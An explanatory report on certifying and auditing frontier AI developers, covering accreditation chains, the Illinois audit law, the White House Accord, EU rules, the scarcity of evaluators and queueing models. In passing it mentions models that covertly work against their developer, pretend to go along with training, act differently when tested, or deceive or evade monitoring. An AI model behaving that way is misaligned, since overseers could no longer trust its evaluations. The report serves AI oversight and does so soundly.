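# Accrediting AI evaluators when a few bodies certify many developers

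## Certification, accreditation and what a certificate is worth

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a company, a product or a way of working meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a formal statement by another organisation that the outside body is competent and impartial enough to do the checking. Both practices are older than the AI industry. Companies have long held certificates for quality management, information security or food safety, which are among the examples in *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, then a world association of accreditors.

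AI developers, the companies that build AI models or systems, are relatively new to certification. Laws and voluntary agreements of 2026 call for some of them to let outside bodies check their safety practices, but few bodies can do that work. A small number of certifiers (here, any outside bodies whose verdicts on developers other people rely on) may therefore end up judging a large and growing number of developers. How much people should trust the resulting certificates depends a good deal on how certification works in general, and therefore on who checks whom.

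### From the standard to the accreditor

Certification starts with a standard, a document that lists requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish many standards, and their involvement ends there. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them, so the common phrase "ISO certified" is a little misleading.

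A developer that wants a certificate first arranges its own work to fit the standard. It then hires a certifier, pays a fee, and provides records and access to staff. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines the terms for what follows. In an audit, the certifier gathers information and judges objectively how far the developer fulfils the requirements. The certifier then reviews whether the audit was adequate, decides whether the developer has shown that it fulfils them, and if so issues a statement. Strictly, "certification" means only that last step, when a third party takes it. The statement conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC note that it gives no legal guarantee by itself.

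Certificates also have to be maintained. IAS (2021), an American accreditor, describes the usual cycle for management systems. The certifier carries out a first audit in two stages, surveillance audits in the first and second years, and a renewal audit in the third. If the developer stops meeting the requirements between audits, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

An accreditor, in turn, examines the certifier. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), the US accreditor in the case below, grants accreditation for at most five years. According to its *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022), ANAB assesses the certifier's office at least once a year and also "witnesses" audits, meaning that its own people watch the certifier's auditors at work. ANAB vouches for the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency. The certifier alone judges each developer, so a customer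 who trusts that judgment relies on ANAB only indirectly.

Accreditors have an international organisation above them too, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has taken over the roles of two older associations. Accreditation is not compulsory everywhere, and ISO tells companies that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable. An accreditor's authority can come from a government, from contracts or from market acceptance.

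### One certificate, followed through the chain

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs how it develops, sells or uses AI. ANAB opened a programme to accredit certifiers for the standard the next month. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports that 15 certifiers had applied and that the first few were nearing the end of the process.

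In September 2024 Schellman (2024), an audit and accounting firm based in Florida, announced that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that Schellman had certified its AI management system. ISO and IEC wrote the requirements, Anthropic built a system to meet them, Schellman audited that system and issued the certificate, and ANAB accredited Schellman. This took about thirteen months from the publication of the standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists among its requirements ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, which was published later in 2025, after Anthropic had been certified. Other certifiers have since been accredited. BSI (2026), a British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch accreditors, and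 ANAB's accreditation of the accounting firm Aprio (2026) took effect in April 2026.

What did Schellman have to check? The requirements, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), leave a surprising amount to the organisation under audit:

- It determines the boundaries of its own management system, and so which of its activities the certificate covers.
- It sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.
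- It assesses the possible consequences of its AI for itself, for individuals and for societies, estimates how likely they are where that is applicable, and compares the result with its own criteria.
- It picks controls (measures that reduce or otherwise modify a risk), compares them with a reference list in the standard, and justifies in writing whatever it leaves out. One permitted justification is that its own risk assessment found a control unnecessary.
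- Its management approves the plan and accepts the risks that remain.

An auditor can fail a company that has no such process, or that has one on paper but ignores it. This has some value, because a company that must write down which risks it accepts will find it harder to claim later that it never thought about them. But these clauses set no maximum level of risk, so two developers could build equally dangerous models, set very different limits for themselves, and both deserve the certificate.

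The scope of a certificate also matters. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs readers with questions about the consumer versions elsewhere. This doesn't establish what the certified system includes, so one has to read the certificate itself, which is available through the company's online Trust Center.

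### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, designation

People use these terms loosely, but the differences matter to anyone who has to rely on a result. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so stakeholders expect different things from the same exercise.

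In the AI industry, an evaluation usually tests a model by giving it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and measuring how well it does. The evaluator may report the score without judging whether it is acceptable. An audit compares something with requirements set beforehand. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of people who work in AI assurance, distinguishes a technical audit, which looks at a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias, from a compliance audit, which looks at whether an organisation completed its required processes. Either kind of audit can end in a list of findings. Certification adds a formal statement that the requirements are met.

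Certification can also mean that a person has passed a professional examination, and Groves and colleagues use the word this way. A "certified AI auditor" may therefore work for a firm that no accreditor has ever examined, since accreditation applies to the firm. Companies also confuse the two terms. Salesforce announced in a headline that it had earned an ISO 42001 certification, but wrote in the text below that it had achieved "ISO 42001 accreditation", which is for bodies that certify other organizations.

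Designation is governmental authorisation of a body to perform specified assessment activities, according to an older edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary reproduced by the German metrology institute PTB. IANZ's *Designated conformity assessment body* describes how, under some trade agreements, New Zealand's government appoints an authority that designates local bodies with demonstrated competence, so that exporters can have their goods assessed at home against the importing country's requirements. The notified bodies of EU product law and the independent verification organizations planned in California are similar. Accreditation attests to a body's competence, while designation also gives its verdicts legal effect. A government may or may not require accreditation before designating a body.

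Registration can mean much less, because an entry is worth only what the applicant had to show to be listed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an example from a private registry, shows customers that the company claims an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the assurance comes from the audit behind the entry.

ISO/IEC defines a third party as a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing being assessed. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company they review, and call the rest second-party. Schellman, which Anthropic engaged, meets the first definition but not the second. The concern about such contracts can also be put in ISO/IEC terms, which separate independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). A certifier may be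 independent of its client but not impartial, because it wants to keep the client.

### What each check can tell

A certificate for a management system, a test of a model's capabilities and an audit against a published safety framework cover different things, but any of them can lead to a headline that a developer "passed an independent safety check".

The management-system certificate certifies that the organisation has, and follows, an orderly process for finding and handling the risks of its AI. The capability test shows whether a particular model, with particular tools and safeguards, can do a particular thing. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a document in which a developer commits in advance to steps such as running certain tests before a release and adding protections once a model reaches a given level of ability. An audit against the framework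 checks whether the developer met those commitments.

A developer can do well in one kind of assessment and badly in another. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide an amateur through breaking into a company's network. The developer may still hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificate, because it identified this risk, judged it tolerable under its own criteria and recorded the decision. It may also pass a framework audit, if the framework promised extra protections only for models more capable than this one. Conversely, a developer whose model proves harmless in a capability test may do badly in a framework audit because it skipped half of the tests it had promised. A management-system certificate carries over when the developer releases its next model, because it concerns the organisation, whereas a capability test of the old model provides little evidence about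 the new one.

ANSI says that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services," but companies do not always keep to that limit. Anthropic's announcement stayed fairly close to the standard, claiming independent validation that the company had put a framework for managing risks in place. IBM, another Schellman client, wrote that its certification validates that Granite, its family of language models, "aligns with internationally recognized best practices", which is a claim about the models rather than the company's processes.

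Accreditation also does not cover the three equally. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* lists AI programmes for bodies that certify management systems and for bodies that certify people. An evaluator that tests models for dangerous capabilities fits neither description.

### Credibility as a probability

IBM also reported that its certification took under three months and ended with no non-conformities. A well-prepared company would get that result from a strict audit, but a badly prepared one might also get it from a lax audit. There is no particular reason to suspect a lax audit in IBM's case, but a reader of the announcement cannot tell which kind took place, and the same is true of nearly every certificate.

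It helps to put this as a probability. The credibility of a certificate is the probability that a developer meets the requirements, given that it passed. Three quantities determine it: the share *c* of assessed developers that do meet the requirements, the share *t* of those that pass, and the share *f* of the others that pass anyway, which is the false-pass rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

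credibility = (*c* × *t*) / (*c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

If a certifier assesses 1,000 developers, 700 of which meet the requirements, and passes 95% of those 700, it issues 665 deserved certificates. If it also passes 20% of the other 300, it issues 60 undeserved ones, and a certified developer has a 665 in 725 chance, or 92%, of meeting the requirements. If it passes 60% of them instead, it issues 180 undeserved certificates and the chance falls to 79%. Before certification the chance is 70%, so a certificate from the stricter certifier raises it by 22 percentage points and one from the laxer certifier raises it by 9.

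The starting share matters as well. The table keeps the 95% pass rate for compliant developers and varies the other two quantities.

| False-pass rate | Credibility if 70% comply | Credibility if 40% comply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 93% |
| 20% | 92% | 76% |
| 60% | 79% | 51% |
| 95% | 70% | 40% |

In the bottom row, compliant and non-compliant developers pass equally often, so the certificate gives no information about compliance. The right-hand column is probably the better guide for new and difficult requirements, which many developers will not yet meet. In that column, at a false-pass rate of 60%, a certified developer is only slightly more likely than not to be compliant. Passing more of the compliant developers hardly raises credibility. If all 700 passed instead of 665, credibility at a false-pass rate of 20% would still be 92%.

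The model is crude. Developers repair faults that audits find, so certification can raise the share of developers that comply as well as measure it, and *c* has to mean the share that complies when the verdict is given. Credibility is also relative to the certificate's requirements. If an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is 92% credible, there is a 92% chance that the developer runs a conforming management system, which does not mean there is a 92% chance that its models are safe.

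Outsiders can't observe the false-pass rate. They see at most how many developers pass. With the figures above, a certifier with a false-pass rate of 60% passes 84.5% of its clients. A certifier with a false-pass rate of 20% has the same published pass rate if 86% of its clients are in compliance, but its certificates are 97% credible, compared with 79% for the first certifier. To tell the two apart, someone has to repeat part of their work and compare the answers. Until someone does, the best available evidence is what is known about the conditions under which certifiers let bad cases through. The rest of this report examines what moves the false-pass rate, and in particular what happens to it as developers multiply faster than certifiers.

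## Who must be checked, and who can check them

In December 2026, very few companies have to let an outside body check how safely they build AI, and very few outside bodies could do the checking. There may be enough bodies for some of the checks the rules require. An experienced audit firm can tell whether a developer kept the records it promised to keep, but judging whether the developer tested its newest model properly takes specialist evaluators, who are much scarcer.

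### The Illinois audit

Illinois has the firmest rule, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that meets only the computing test must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. California and New York use the same two thresholds,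 but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither state's frontier law requires an audit.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains most of what a developer has to do:

- It must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections that apply beyond them, and the security of unreleased models.
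- With each new model it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send the state summaries of its assessments of the risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. This combines a framework audit with an audit of controls. The developer still defines its own thresholds, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor does not have to test any model.

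Auditors need some technical knowledge. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test, before each release, whether the model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Any competent auditor can confirm that a test took place in March and that a senior manager signed the result. But a careless test, with weak prompts and no attempt to get around the model's refusals, would leave the same paperwork as a careful one. Someone on the audit team needs to have run such tests to tell the two apart.

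The legislators seem to have recognised this. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase common in accountancy, and must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm with no such staff could therefore qualify by hiring consultants. This considerably widens the choice of audit firms, but the consultants would have to come from the same small group of specialists that everyone else wants to hire.

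Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The section requires neither accreditation nor state designation, and the developer chooses its own auditor. If a developer picked a firm with a weak claim to competence, the state would presumably have to challenge that claim afterwards, once it had the audit report.

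The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who began immediately would have little compliance to examine. Developers have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy, so the public will probably see the first reports well into 2028. Some demand for audits may come sooner, because Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

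A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone is a weak reason to accept a demanding auditor, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general would cost more than the fine.

### The White House Accord

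The federal government has taken a voluntary route. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

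The outside body assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This assessment differs from the Illinois audit, because a developer could have excellent monitoring and still neglect half of its published framework, or follow the framework and have poor monitoring.

On December 3 administration officials met with the companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from the White House's statement:

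| Date | What the signatories are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety"; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

Oddly, a signatory has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This may do no harm if the auditor helps point out gaps in the standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later be checking some of its own work.

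The accord does not say who may be the auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define what qualifies an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism still holds. In terms of the credibility formula, the accord sets a date for the verdict but includes nothing that would limit the false-pass rate.

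### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, and outside bodies have a role in both.

Most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, including those that build software for hiring or for scoring loan applicants. Developers need a notified body mainly in two cases. The first is biometrics, such as remote face recognition, if the developer has not fully applied the official European technical standards or if those standards do not yet exist. The later the standards arrive, the more biometrics developers will need a notified body. The second case is AI in products that already need outside assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do.

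Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives member states more time to designate notified bodies, which the European Commission lists in a public database, NANDO. These bodies will mostly be product-testing and certification companies. Their clients will include scanner and camera makers that have never trained a large model, so this work draws on few of the people who could audit a frontier developer.

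For the general-purpose models that could pose the gravest risks, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice from 2025. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to having qualified independent external evaluators test such a model, in addition to running its own tests. The developer may skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been properly assessed. It may also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any.

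That second exception reflects the state of the market, and it would be hard to demand tests that nobody can carry out. But it also lets developers run fewer external tests when evaluators are scarce, without breaking the code. The Illinois audit section has no such exception, so a developer that can't find a good auditor has to take a worse one or risk the penalty.

### The outside assessors so far

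Two of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have named outside assessors. Comparable announcements from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are hard to find, and the first deadline is less than a month away.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) came first, in October. It recalls the company's promise under the accord and announces that Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that these organisations' assessments support its commitments under the accord.

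| Developer | Assessor | Announced scale | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Risk assessments with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not stated | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report |
| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Early stage | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer |
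| OpenAI | METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not stated | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

Only some of this resembles an audit, and the work of METR's people at Anthropic comes closest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. They may publish findings on Anthropic's practices as well as its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings.

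The work at OpenAI is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI decides on any further access, approves the staff who take part, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work, so it looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny.

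The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If that is right, OpenAI has engaged four capable evaluators but still lacks the kind of auditor that Illinois will require. It may still have done enough to satisfy the accord, which allows an "auditor or evaluator" and covers only the controls.

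OpenAI offers a partial answer in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer's offices, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Standards are missing for nearly every arrangement in the table. Each pair of organisations has had to work out its own terms, and that negotiation takes up the time of the same few experts.

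### How many specialists there are

The table lists six different assessors. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic, could become a seventh. Irregular, a company that tests how well models can hack, is another established evaluator. Governments also have evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but a government institute decides for itself what to test and does not sell annual audits. Whichever of these are counted, perhaps ten independent organisations have a public record of evaluating frontier models.

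The number of organisations overstates the supply of evaluators, because several of them specialise in one area. SecureBio can judge a chapter on biological weapons but would not claim to judge how a developer monitors its software agents. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. A full audit of one developer's framework would cover separate parts on weapons, hacking, loss of control and the security of the model itself, so a lead auditor might need people from three or four of these organisations at once.

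A count of people would be better. Few of the announcements give one, but they allow a rough calculation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months on four questions about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safeguards. That is two person-years of work on one part of one developer's risks. If ten developers each bought that much work every year, they would need 20 full-time specialists, or 60 if each wanted a permanent team of six, as METR has at Anthropic.

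Why should it be hard to find sixty people? A large accounting firm could move that many between offices without anyone outside noticing.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for the leading evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Even at an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, that would pay for about 140 person-years. But METR plans to spend the money on other work besides risk assessments, including studying what models can do on their own, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and investigating incidents. An evaluator that does research has other uses for its best people, and they would probably leave if it stopped, since doing research keeps their knowledge current.

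The job requirements also shrink the pool of evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to go along with its training, and who hold no equity in the company they assess. People with this knowledge often gained it at a developer, where employees commonly receive equity. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which are sensible rules, but each excludes some candidates.

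On-site review also limits how fast one team can move from client to client. Under the Illinois law, a developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. A specialist can work at only one developer's site at a time. These precautions are reasonable, because the material might help a thief or a rival, but they make each audit slower than it would be if auditors could take the files with them.

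### How many audit firms there are

Supply looks different for management-system certificates. The 15 certifiers that had applied to ANAB are only part of it, since accreditors in other countries also accredit firms for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, which certifies AI management systems, is also a notified body under existing EU product law, so it could use different staff to meet demand from several regimes.

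New firms can also join within a reasonable time. A certifier that already audits information security has the offices, procedures and most of the skills, but needs to train some of its auditors in AI. If demand doubled, more firms would probably apply to join, and the wait for a certificate might lengthen for a year or so before shortening again.

The accounting profession is also entering this field. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, a company that combines AI standards with insurance. It pairs the SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on how a service company protects its customers' data, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The certification includes technical tests, repeated every quarter. This goes beyond the usual management-system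 audit because someone has to test the agent itself and retest it as the risks change.

The joint offering may not add to the supply of frontier auditors, however. Many people can learn to test whether a customer-service agent gives away private data, but finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test is still a research problem. An accounting firm that took on an Illinois audit would know how to handle evidence and conflicts of interest, but would have to find the research skills elsewhere. It could acquire specialists, as Accenture's work for Anthropic through its AI business Faculty suggests. This may give the specialists a better-funded employer, but it doesn't increase their number.

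Audit firms are short of the knowledge needed to judge capability tests, and the specialist evaluators who have it are short of staff. A developer should have little trouble buying an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but may find that everyone who could give a credible opinion on its capability tests is busy.

### How many developers the rules cover, and what would add to them

Nobody has published an official list of the developers that Illinois covers. Five of the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) build frontier models and have, alone or with their affiliates, far more than $500 million in revenue. Nvidia also has the revenue, but it is less clear whether its own models pass the computing threshold. The same doubt applies to Microsoft, Amazon and the biggest Chinese developers. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, so any count of covered developers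 is a guess, but five to ten seems reasonable. Illinois will have better information from January 1, 2027, when large frontier developers must start filing a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

| Regime | Developers covered, December 2026 | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | About 5 to 10 (estimate), from 2028 | An independent auditor with access to frontier-safety expertise |
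| White House Accord | 6 | An external auditor or evaluator, undefined |
| EU code, safety chapter | Probably somewhat more than Illinois, among those that signed | Qualified external evaluators, if available |
| EU high-risk rules | Many more, from late 2027 | Notified bodies, for some systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that wants a certificate | Certifiers, with or without accreditation |

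The first three rows overlap heavily, so adding them up would double-count. For the same reason, more state laws like Illinois's would not necessarily mean many more developers to check. If New York required audits under its existing thresholds, the requirement would apply to nearly the same companies, and one well-planned audit might serve both states. Illinois already lets a developer comply through a federal rule instead, provided the rule requires audits at least as strict. Congress is considering one candidate, the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes independent third-party evaluation. California has taken another approach, with new laws on approving AI auditors.

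What would enlarge the number is more companies crossing the thresholds, and there are several ways for this to happen.

Cheaper computing is the simplest way for more developers to cross the Illinois threshold, which is a fixed number of operations. If the cost of an operation fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $24 million four years later, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford. The count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to improve a model it already has, without a single enormous run.

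A small laboratory with a very large model also becomes a large frontier developer if a company with enough revenue acquires control of it, because the revenue of affiliates counts. This is true even if the parent's revenue comes from outside AI.

An ambiguity in the definition could matter more than either. The computing total includes the original training run and any modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A bank that downloads a freely available model and adjusts it for its own use performs only a tiny fraction of the operations that went into training it. But if the original run took more than 10^26 operations and counts towards the bank's total, the bank may be a frontier developer, and so may hundreds of other large companies that do the same. A narrower reading, under which a company answers only for computing it carried out itself, seems closer to what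 the legislators wanted, because the Act applies to those who train a frontier model "using computing power" of that size. The text does not quite settle the question, but the state agency that administers the Act could do so with guidance.

Crowell & Moring observe that the accord purports to speak for companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and that far more companies deploy models than train them. If companies that build products on other people's models also began to promise outside audits, audit firms would get most of the new work, because checking a deployer's controls is closer to what they already do.

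Finding enough evaluators would be harder if there were more frontier developers. Once the Illinois duty is in force, a company that crosses the thresholds has 90 days before it must retain an auditor. ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation about eight months after opening the programme, to a firm that already knew how to audit. Evaluators need years of research experience to find the flaws in a developer's own tests.

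## How limited capacity delays and thins out assessments

When more developers want assessments than the specialists can handle, the specialists can either make developers wait or spend less time on each assessment. Long waits annoy developers, but shorter assessments make it more likely that a dangerous model or a neglected safety process passes, and the people who rely on the result may never find out.

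### What an assessment uses up

The best-known shortage is of specialists. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, few experts combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with skill at capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Many people have one of these skills. A biologist new to language models may give up after two refusals, and a good prompter may not notice that the protocol the model finally produces would fail in a laboratory.

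Assessments also need secure access. To find out what a model can do without its safeguards, evaluators often want a version with some of them removed. This version would be valuable to a criminal, so the evaluator has to guard it about as well as the developer does. The Forum expects assessors to show they can handle such access before they get it. A new evaluator therefore has to pay for secure computers, staff vetting and procedures before it has its first client.

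The third input is computing power. Repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of it, and the Frontier Model Forum says that assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, says that evaluators generally have a fraction of the computing budget and staff that developers have. Evaluators also lose time to mundane problems. The developer may limit how many queries they can send per minute, a very large model may respond so slowly that the connection times out, or a bug may appear only after a test has run for hours. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the earlier results may no longer apply.

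Finally, an assessment takes up the developer's staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, build the safeguards around them, find documents and answer questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the employees who know how to do this may have no time for it. They suggest that developers appoint a liaison and use standard terms, so that each assessment needs less negotiation. This would help, but the employees who can explain a new model are probably busiest just before its release, when outside testers need them, and hiring more evaluators would not free up their time.

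### How long external evaluations last

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, separate from the 20-day public call for evaluators. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

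Both papers appeared in January 2026, before the longer arrangements of that autumn, such as Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI. In one week, a team of the same size could do about a seventeenth of that work. But the OpenAI arrangement is a pilot at a single company, and it doesn't establish how much time evaluators will get at other developers.

Charnock and colleagues argue that one to three weeks is often only enough time to find obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can run public benchmarks and try familiar ways around the safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs for a complicated task, or repeat the tests that failed for technical reasons. This is plausible, although it rests on evaluators' experience rather than on an experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of time with the same model. But longer windows can delay a release,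 and a developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing a version nobody will use.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which give some idea of what greater depth would take.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
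| 2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with ongoing access | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They regarded level 1 as the most advanced practice at the time and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. They call their cost figures loose and very uncertain estimates, and several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits. Still, even moving from level 1 to level 2 extends the work from weeks to months, and it requires the same few people.

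### A worked example of a queue

Suppose a team takes six weeks to complete an average assessment, or about 8.7 assessments a year. If requests arrived at regular intervals and every assessment took exactly six weeks, the team could accept eight a year and no developer would have to wait. In practice, two developers may ask in the same week, and one assessment may take ten weeks. When this happens, the team falls behind, and the less spare capacity it has, the longer it takes to catch up.

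The simplest textbook model of this, called M/M/1, assumes one team with random arrivals and random durations. If *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use, then

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × length of one assessment

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast for any real evaluator.

| Requests a year | Share of capacity in use | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|
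| 4 | 46% | 5 weeks |
| 6 | 69% | 13.5 weeks |
| 7 | 81% | 25 weeks |
| 8 | 92% | 72 weeks |
| 10 | 115% | Grows without limit |

Going from seven requests a year to eight almost triples the wait, because the team's spare capacity falls from 1.7 assessments a year to 0.7. At ten requests, the team can't keep up unless it works faster. To hold the average wait at 25 weeks, it would have to cut each assessment to about 4.4 weeks, roughly a quarter less than before. At 20 requests, it would have to cut each one to about 2.4 weeks, well inside the range where Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to find mostly obvious problems.

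The queueing model is unrealistic in several ways. If every assessment took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. If developers tended to release models in the same month, it would be longer. A team that starts with no backlog would also take years to reach these averages. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators choose clients partly by the risk they expect and partly by what they can learn from the work, whereas the queueing model assumes they take clients in order of arrival. A developer whose AI system seems to offer little of either may therefore get no place in the queue.

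Release dates probably matter most. A developer that plans to release a model in five weeks will not join a 25-week queue. It will offer evaluators whatever time it has, which they can accept or decline. In pre-release testing, a shortage of evaluators is therefore likely to result mainly in short assessments, which is consistent with the windows of a few days reported above.

### Why a thinner assessment is harder to see

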